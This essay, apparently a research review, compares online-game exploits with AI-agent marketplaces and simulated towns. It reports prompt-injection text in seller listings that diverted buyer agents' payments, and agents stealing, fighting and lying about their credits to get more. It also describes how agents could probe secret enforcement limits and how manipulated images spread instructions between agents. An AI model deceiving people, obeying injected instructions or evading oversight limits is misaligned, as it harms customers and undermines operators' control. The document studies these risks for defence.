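The most likely explanation is that buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Suppose all three businesses on a short list are suitable, but only 10 of the 100 on a long list are. If replies arrive in random order, a buyer that contacts everyone and takes the first reply makes a suitable purchase every time from the short list but only about 10 percent of the time from the long one. The longer list only slows down a buyer that waits and compares the offers.

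In a separate test of three competing offers, every model chose the first one between 60 and 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business. That range is too high for at least one case, since GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold advantage.

The samples also look small. Those two percentages match 9 and 2 choices out of 15, which would fit five runs with three customers each. If so, the first of three equal offers would be chosen nine or more times by chance about 3 percent of the time. The bias is still convincing because it appeared in every model. It is less clear how much it harmed customers in this test, since taking the first offer did no harm if all three were equally good.

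Models differed much more in how easily sellers could fool them. Some businesses' descriptions included fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. The disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks but was vulnerable to the most aggressive instructions in the restaurant market. An operator's marketplace rule could therefore work in tests with one model but fail when customers use another.

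The experiment probably understates what sellers would do, because neither buyers nor sellers learned from earlier transactions. In EVE Online, five players took only days to build a business on a new reward formula. Sellers that learned how buyers choose would have a strong reason to prioritize replying first over improving their food. Researchers could test this by letting sellers adapt and, in half the runs, delivering all offers at the same moment.

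### A town with crime

The simulated town attracted far more press attention than the marketplace. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, describes five copies of a town, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. All ten agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one copy, Grok 4.1 Fast in another, Gemini 3 Flash in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth. The fifth mixed all four models. The rules and starting conditions were the same in all five copies.

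Each agent started with three credits and needed credits to restore its energy. An agent died if its energy reached zero. To earn more credits, agents presented their achievements every few days and voted on who deserved a grant. They could also ask each other for credits or steal them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software let agents steal, burn buildings and punch each other. Agents could pass new laws, or punish one another, with 70 percent of the vote.

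The table combines Akkil and colleagues' results with crime totals from Fortune (2026) for the Grok town and Gizmodo for the Gemini town. A crime here means a successful punch, theft or act of arson. The last column counts deceptions that the researchers confirmed from the records.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
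| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The Grok agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they cast no votes, barely cooperated and died too, so a low crime rate alone doesn't mean a town worked.

The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents repeatedly announced that they had no credits and were about to shut down, and asked others to send one, when records showed that they still had some. The town had 18 confirmed deceptions, the highest count in the table, but it also kept all its agents for the full 15 days. Its average of 1.2 a day was close to the Grok town's average of about one a day before that town died out.

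Akkil and colleagues found that 98 percent of individual votes in the Claude town were in favour. Gizmodo misreported this as the town passing 98 percent of its 58 proposals. The agents do seem to have agreed to nearly everything, although their instructions told them not to.

The researchers used another AI model to search the logs for deception, then checked its findings against the records. In the mixed town, the model flagged 28 cases, of which the researchers could confirm only 12. Some of the false alarms were agents truthfully reporting that someone else had stolen or burned something, so an operator that punished every flagged agent would have punished these witnesses too.

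### What the prompts encouraged

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the developers said the models turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. This explanation fits the Grok town poorly, since it had 183 crimes in four days.

The instructions are a more obvious possible cause. Each agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed ways to restore it. One was to "assert social dominance through physical interactions", with punching as the first example. The next sentence described physical violence as criminal. Agents were also told that they would lose energy and influence faster if they only talked or watched.

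Some of the roles the designers assigned gave agents a reason to do what the rules prohibited. They told the "conflict mediator" to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and the intelligence specialist to "take what you can". The town was therefore not a neutral test of whether agents obey the law.

The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude agents had the same prompts and committed no crimes. The models evidently responded differently to a mixture of prohibition and encouragement. But every town had the encouragement, so the study can't show how much crime it caused. Emergence AI could find out by removing punching from the list in half of its runs, or by giving agents enough credits that they didn't need to steal.

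### The same model in different company

In the mixed town, three agents used Gemini, three used Grok, two used Claude and two used GPT-5-mini. Crimes made up 0.4 percent of the Grok agents' actions there, compared with 4.6 percent in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained the Grok agents. They conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it, so a model that passes safety tests on its own may behave differently among other models.

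The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison only weakly supports it. The three Grok agents were a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist, whereas in the all-Grok town, Grok played every role, including conflict mediator. The specialist committed nine of the three agents' ten crimes. The Gemini agents varied even more. One committed 114 crimes, another 102, and the third, which was the conflict mediator, only 3. Since agents with the same model in the same town differed this much, a difference between two towns could easily come from roles or chance.

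The Claude agents' crime rate moved in the other direction, from zero to 0.04 percent of actions, because one agent committed three crimes. A better test would rotate the models through all the roles over many runs.

### How many runs count as evidence

Emergence AI ran each version of the town several times and reports that the broad outcomes were consistent, but its published results describe one run of each. So Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is better.

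The thousands of logged actions don't solve this problem. Agents in one town react to each other, so a single theft on the first day can start a feud that accounts for 50 later crimes. For questions about whole societies, each run is one observation. If an outcome has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it in all of $n$ independent runs is $p^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the lowest probability that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

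$$p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 5 percent after one run, 55 percent after five and 74 percent after ten. If "several" meant five, a model whose town collapsed in all five runs might still avoid collapse in almost half of any further runs.

More runs would fix this, and they are much easier to arrange than another EverQuest server, but repeating a run exactly can be difficult. The AI Economist used trained networks that could be saved and a world that could be restarted from the same random numbers. Emergence World is harder to repeat because it relied on models hosted by their owners, who can withdraw them, and gave agents internet access, although its designers can turn off the live feeds. Researchers can keep their own copies of open models, such as those used in Magentic Marketplace, and rerun a test years later.

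The results also go out of date quickly. Emergence AI's paper from May 2026 tested Gemini 3 Flash, and by October Google had Gemini 4. The team had chosen cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. A finding about one model's crime rate may therefore not apply to the agents that companies deploy. A flaw that appears in every model tested, such as the preference for first offers, is more likely to persist, but researchers would still need to check.

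### Agents that can finish a game

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four Gemini 4 agents had completed Minecraft by killing its final boss, the Ender Dragon. The run took 27 hours and cost an estimated $520 in computing charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. The agents wrote 2,783 small programs and died 605 times on the Easy setting. Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, quotes the researchers as saying they believe this was the first time AI agents had completed the game from start to finish without help.

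The run is evidence of the agents' capability but not of how they respond to rule changes. Its cost, about $4.80 per agent per hour, helps explain why simulated populations are so small. EVE Online has about 23,000 accounts online at once, and replacing them with such agents would cost about $110,000 an hour, or $80 million for a 30-day month. Cheaper models would reduce the bill but might play differently.

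One way to get a larger population is to have other people supply the agents. SpaceMolt is a text-based online game in which AI agents trade, form factions and fight wars across hundreds of star systems. Early on, in February, Ars Technica's *No humans allowed* (2026) found only a handful of agents there. The article also mentions people posing as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. If people did the same in SpaceMolt, a researcher would need to identify the humans among the agents, instead of the bots among the humans as in other online games. SpaceMolt is also not a controlled experiment, and nobody seems to have published a study of a rule change in it.

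### DeepMind's work with EVE Online

EVE Online could offer a much richer test. In May 2026 its developer, newly independent as Fenris Creations, announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Tom's Hardware reported that Google also bought a minority stake in the company. According to GamingOnLinux (2026), the partners want to study long-term planning, memory and continual learning, which means learning new skills without losing old ones.

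Scarr (2026), in *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*, notes that SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent that plays games through the screen and ordinary controls, has a fairly short memory because it has to react quickly. This is a limitation in EVE Online, where a decision to build a large ship or betray an ally may take months to produce results.

Moufarek and Bolton (2026) explain in *From Atari to EVE Online* that DeepMind's research with AI agents begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, separate from live players. It will then move to EVE Frontier, a related game with programmable structures, to study how people and agents can share a world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself only once they were mature. One Google system already reaches players there, but only as a guide that uses Gemini to answer beginners' questions.

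Moufarek and Bolton's August statement sets out these plans but reports no research results from EVE. EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* describes a 320-kilometre race in which the game's developers tried AI pilots, but a race tests flying rather than how a population adapts to new incentives.

The stated aims are to make agents more capable and don't include testing rules, but the offline copy would suit such tests very well. For example, researchers could replay the 2019 blackout by running the same two months with and without the list of nearby pilots, 20 times each, while keeping every other rule the same.

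Researchers could test whether such results carry over to people by starting with rule changes whose effects on players are already fairly well known. If the list disappeared and the agents kept hunting in null-sec as before, they would be a poor stand-in for human players.

Even a match could be misleading, because the language models' training data may include accounts of the blackout, and the agents could be repeating what players did. A patch released after the model's training would be a fairer test. Researchers could record the agents' response before the patch reached the live game, then compare it with the players' response.

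## Applying the evidence to deployed AI agents

A company that opens a marketplace to AI agents could use the record of online games as a guide to what will go wrong. It would be assuming that players behave like other people and that AI agents behave like players. The first assumption matters even in a market of AI agents, because people own the agents and decide what to ask of them.

### From players to people in general

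Dmitri Williams, who worked on the EverQuest II study, proposed the "mapping principle" in 2008. A behaviour maps if people do it in a virtual world in much the same way as they do outside it, and researchers have to check this for each behaviour. Buying less at a higher price probably maps, since shoppers everywhere do it, but walking into an epidemic to see the bodies probably doesn't, because dead characters come back to life.

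Lehdonvirta's objection to treating game worlds as isolated applies here too. EVE Online corporations recruit by time zone, and attackers start battles at hours inconvenient for the defenders. In another game, some prices rose and fell over the day because Japanese and North American players wanted different goods. Lehdonvirta describes EVE Online as a "social world", a concept from the sociologist Anselm Strauss, and compares it to judo or London finance.

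Lehdonvirta objects that the players in Castronova's study of EverQuest's markets could have voted for a meeting place on a forum or brought the custom from another server. Both are possible, but a forum vote is still a way to coordinate. Copying between servers would have made their markets more alike, so it can't explain why servers with the same code had different markets. Lehdonvirta also accepts research that treats players as a large group of people, for example on economic decisions, which is enough to study how people respond to a rule.

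Self-selection is a bigger problem for averages. People who enjoy looking for loopholes may be unusually common in EVE Online, and players who hate a rule can quit. But exploits depend on the most determined few. If each of $N$ people independently has a probability $p$ of finding and using a flaw, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each of a million players has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying something, at least one of them will almost certainly try it. If a million other people were each ten times less likely to try it, the chance of at least one doing so would still be 63 percent. Games are therefore a better guide to what somebody will eventually try than to how many people will try it.

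Stakes are usually lower in games too. A player who loses a ship loses some hours of effort, while losing a job or savings can ruin a life, so people probably take risks more readily in games than they would elsewhere. Some players have real money at stake, though, including gold farmers and investors in Counter-Strike 2 knives. Higher stakes also don't necessarily make people more honest, because they increase the reward for cheating as well as the fear of punishment.

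Another objection is that people play for the sake of playing. The historian Johan Huizinga defined play as "connected with no material interest", and *Presence and Flow* reports that players asked about their motives say "because it's fun". The paper lists four motives proposed by the game designer Richard Bartle (exploring, achieving, socialising and dominating others) and a fifth, immersion, that emerged from a survey. A player who kills strangers for amusement won't respond to a fine as a thief would. Lehdonvirta replies that play can be laborious and occasionally lucrative, and that ordinary life has game-like rules and stakes of its own. This reply works best for things people do for profit, such as gold farming, and evidence about killing for fun is much less likely to carry over.

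### What players and AI agents share

Software that enforces a rule checks only what it was programmed to check, whether a person or a program is using the account. Many exploits therefore don't depend on human psychology. Habitat's pawn machines paid more for a crystal ball than a vending machine charged, and any agent comparing prices for a profit could have found the difference.

Operators of game bots and of AI agents can both add accounts at little cost. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that developers can easily duplicate a software agent and spread its training costs over millions of copies. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, warn of Sybil attacks, in which one person creates many fake identities to undermine a network. They mention a case much like gold farming, in which somebody defrauded Spotify of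 millions of dollars in royalties by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

Discoveries can also spread quickly. Ultima Online's players spread news of a cheat within hours. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which a single manipulated image passed harmful instructions from agent to agent through a network of up to a million. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every compromised agent compromised one more at each step, 20 steps would reach a million agents, because $2^{20}$ is about 1.05 million.

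Agents can settle on incompatible conventions too, as the populations of EverQuest's servers did. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each convention works well if everyone follows it, so testing either agent alone would not have revealed the problem.

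### Where the comparison breaks down

Many AI agents run on the same few models, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 10 percent chance of using a certain flaw. If they act independently, about 100 will use it, and at least one is practically certain to. If they are perfect copies in identical situations, there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 will use it, and otherwise none will. Real agents fall in between because their instructions and histories differ. The chance that at least one agent exploits a given flaw is therefore lower than it would be among a game's players, but the damage is much greater when it happens. Hammond and colleagues suggest using more varied models so that agents don't all fail together. This should help, but varied agents will also find more kinds of flaw, so the operator would face fewer huge exploits but more small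 ones.

Speed makes exploitation more likely because an agent can try thousands of odd combinations in the time a player needs for one. It also increases the losses before anybody reacts. If an exploit earns $10 each time and the operator takes an hour to stop it, a player who repeats it every five minutes makes $120, while an agent that repeats it every second makes $36,000. Hammond and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

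An owner's instructions could raise or lower the risk that an agent exploits a flaw in the rules. A well-trained agent whose owner forbids cheating may pass up flaws that some game player would have used. But an owner who asks only for the highest profit may benefit from an exploit without ever deciding to cheat. Outsiders can also take control of an agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes "agent traps", such as websites built to trick visiting agents into spending money or revealing private information. Exploitation is probably less likely than in games if owners are liable for what their agents do, and more likely if they aren't.

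Agents don't get bored, which makes small, repetitive exploits more likely. A killer in Ultima Online had to spend eight hours online to clear one murder from the record, and an agent could simply wait. Computing costs do limit agents. Each agent in the Minecraft run cost about $4.80 an hour, so an exploit that earns $4 an hour would lose money at that rate, but the agent could write a simple script that collects the money for almost nothing. Agents have less obvious reason than players to hurt others for fun. But Hammond and colleagues caution that models trained on human data can pick up human biases, and that a tendency such as vengefulness could make conflicts worse.

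Most losses in a game fall on people who agreed to play, but an agent that buys goods or publishes text can harm people who never joined the market. Exploitation is also more likely because the agent may earn ordinary money directly, without the black-market buyers that gold farmers need. The operator is less likely to notice these losses, since its logs may not record what happens to outsiders. The law deters exploitation more than a game ban does, but only if investigators can trace the agent to its owner.

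Finally, a game operator can restart a server or take back stolen goods, but nobody can undo a physical injury or the leak of a secret to a competitor. People who expect to keep their gains have more reason to cheat. But Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversal can make developers and users careless, because somebody else has to fix their mistakes. The lack of a reset may therefore make honest owners more careful while encouraging dishonest ones to cheat.

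### What an automated administrator would do

Several groups have proposed ways for software to govern markets and other systems that many agents share. Hammond and colleagues cover cases where agents fail to coordinate, conflict, or collude when they should compete. They suggest that regulators could require software to pause interactions, or return agents to earlier strategies, when behaviour crosses a threshold. The rules could also limit how often agents learn from experience and how many interact at once, for example by charging more when a system is crowded.

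*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of enforcement. AI overseers watch the market, enforce basic rules and flag suspicious activity. A second automated system can temporarily freeze accounts or transactions while it gathers evidence. People decide only the most complex, novel or serious cases. Tomašev and colleagues also consider giving agents their own currency, so that a crash in the agents' market would be less likely to spread to the ordinary economy.

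*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes more tools for the administrator. The administrator would charge agents for burdens they place on others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive text. Circuit breakers would slow down unusually fast agents and, in an emergency, pause all non-essential activity. Every agent would need a cryptographic identity traceable to a legal owner. Before a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a stake, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found its conduct malicious or negligent.

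Chan and colleagues focus on the infrastructure such an administrator would need. A website could give agents a separate channel and close it when a malicious message spreads, without shutting out human visitors. An "oversight layer" would hold doubtful actions for review. Both agents and people could report incidents, and a rollback system would cancel or undo harmful actions.

*Colosseum* (2026) addresses how to audit cooperating agents for collusion. Games offer some idea of what to look for. The five EVE Online players who inflated the price of an implant traded it among themselves, and *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, recommends searching for such circular trades. The paper acknowledges that many of its measures still need to be developed in practice, so the game record is one of the few places to find evidence on similar measures.

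### Trials and gradual release

*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small, supervised pilots, such as a market that manages a university's energy grid. Evidence from games partly supports this. In Arden, a small team copied a game world and measured the effect of one price. But players hardly used EVE Online's starbase bug for years, until changes to the game made it much more profitable. A trial when starbases first appeared could easily have missed the bug, so operators should repeat trials after major changes to rules or prices.

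Participants may also save a good exploit for the launch if they expect to lose their gains when the trial ends. The game record doesn't show how often this happens. Hammond and colleagues suggest testing AI agents with "honeypots", planted opportunities to misbehave while apparently unobserved. These could reveal some hidden misconduct, but only the kinds that the testers anticipated.

Hammond and colleagues favour the gradual deployment of new technologies and model updates. The evidence from games strongly supports adding a comparison group to these rollouts. Activision used one and found within a month that looser matchmaking drove some players away, while CCP had none for its blackout and couldn't separate most of the effects from everything else that happened that summer.

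The operator should compare whole markets instead of agents within one market, because agents under the old and new rules would trade with each other. Copies also make a large test less informative than it looks. If the outcomes of any two of $n$ agents have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 10. Ten separate markets of 100 agents each would be worth about 92 independent agents, but only if the markets didn't influence each other and had no common source of error. Copies of one model could still make the same mistake in all ten.

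### Payout caps, prices and secret limits

Capping payouts limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. RuneScape's trade limit very probably suppressed bots, but players voted to remove it. Traders in Lineage avoided a similar limit by switching characters, and owners of AI agents could likewise switch accounts. If each account can earn at most $100 a day and the operator needs 14 days to notice an exploit, an owner with 1,000 accounts can take $1.4 million. Applying the same cap to each owner instead would limit the loss to $1,400.

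If a price determines a reward, manipulating that price should cost more than it earns. In the earlier example based on EVE Online's loyalty points, ten fake sales at 100 million ISK each raised the reward for destroying an item to about 10 million. A 5 percent fee on each sale would cost the group 50 million ISK, which it would recover after destroying about five items. Every further item would be profit, so a fee is not enough by itself. The operator should also limit how many items it rewards, or ignore the prices of goods that hardly anybody buys.

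The proposed charge for repetitive text has a similar problem. An agent would pay more for text that closely resembled existing entries, so it could save money by rewording duplicates or inventing nonsense. Tomašev and colleagues would reserve the low fee for information that is new and verifiable, and they admit that the administrator would need better ways to estimate its value. Evidence from the games suggests that estimating value would be the hardest part.

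They also recommend keeping the exact triggers for intervention secret, since agents would otherwise stay just below them. Ultima Online's killers did this by spacing out their murders. But secrecy may only delay this. The EVE Online group guessed how the software averaged prices and confirmed the guess with test trades. If a secret limit lies between 1 and 1,000 trades a day, an agent can find it in about ten tests by halving the range each time. If it loses a $15 account whenever it exceeds the limit, the search costs at most $150.

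Secrecy can also make it harder for honest users to correct their behaviour. Evidence from League of Legends suggests, though not conclusively, that explaining penalties helps. An operator could publish the rule and explain each penalty while keeping its detection methods secret.

### Costly identities and deposits

The evidence from games most clearly supports making identities hard to replace. Jagex restricted new free accounts because gold farmers relied on them, and CCP closes mass-produced accounts before they can log in. Linking AI agents to legal owners should likewise discourage people from replacing each banned agent with a new one.

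The same link could fail if people rent out their identities, as happened with adult game accounts in China. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests "proof of personhood", for instance through an iris scan, for schemes that should pay each person only once. This would stop one person from creating a thousand fake identities, but that person could still pay a thousand real people to take part. Chan and colleagues add that collecting identities creates privacy risks, and suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identities and disclose them only when necessary.

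Certificates of good conduct are another option, but games provide little evidence about them. Chan and colleagues note that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TrustARC were less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a certificate.

A deposit makes cheating less attractive, but the necessary amount depends heavily on detection. Suppose an exploit earns $G$, the operator catches it with probability $q$, and an agent that gets caught loses both the gain and its deposit $D$. Cheating is unprofitable on average if

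$$D>\frac{1-q}{q}\,G.$$

To deter an exploit that gains $1,000, the deposit must exceed $9,000 if the operator catches one exploiter in ten, but only $1,000 if it catches half. A $9,000 deposit would keep out many honest small businesses, so it may be better to improve detection than to raise deposits.

The operator also has to avoid confiscating deposits from the innocent. Aion's bot detector and the AI that searched the simulated town for deception both raised false alarms. That is a reason to prefer the temporary freezes in *Virtual Agent Economies* to the automatic forfeiture in *Distributional AGI Safety*, at least until overseers become much more accurate.

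### Reports, pauses and reversal

Hammond and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which are rewards for finding and reporting flaws. If a selfish finder could earn $1,000 from an exploit, with a 10 percent risk of getting caught and losing it, a bounty would have to exceed $900 for reporting to pay better. If getting caught also meant losing a $5,000 deposit, the bounty would only have to exceed $400. These figures illustrate the incentive but don't predict how many people would report, because no published game study compares bounties of different sizes.

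Reports help only if somebody investigates them. CCP overlooked several warnings about the starbase bug years before it found the cause. AI agents could make investigation harder by sending huge numbers of false or duplicate reports, a danger that Chan and colleagues also mention. Paying only for the first report that staff can reproduce would remove much of the incentive to send duplicates.

The proposals also call for detailed, tamper-resistant logs. The evidence from games strongly supports keeping records, since missing data made the Corrupted Blood outbreak almost impossible to measure. But the starbase bug showed that a flaw can go unnoticed even when records exist, so automated administrators should search the records continuously for results that break the rules. In a market for AI services, for example, they could look for payments without a delivery. The automated contracts in *Distributional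 AGI Safety* would do part of this checking by withholding payment until software had verified the work.

Pausing a market can stop an exploit from spreading, but the exploit may return when trading resumes, as Corrupted Blood did when players came back to the cities. An AI agent could keep a malicious instruction in its memory and pass it on later, much as an infected pet could pass on the disease. Before reopening the market, the operator would need to check agents' memories and shared databases as well as the agents that were active during the pause.

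Reversal becomes harder once exploiters have sold their gains to innocent buyers. Chan and colleagues also note that merchants may resist a system that lets customers' agents undo purchases unpredictably. Holding large or unusual rewards for a while before releasing them would avoid some of these disputes. If CCP had held loyalty points for 14 days in 2012, it could have cancelled most of the militia group's gains before anyone spent them, though honest players would have had to wait too. The starbase bug went undiscovered for four years, far longer than any operator could reasonably delay a reward.
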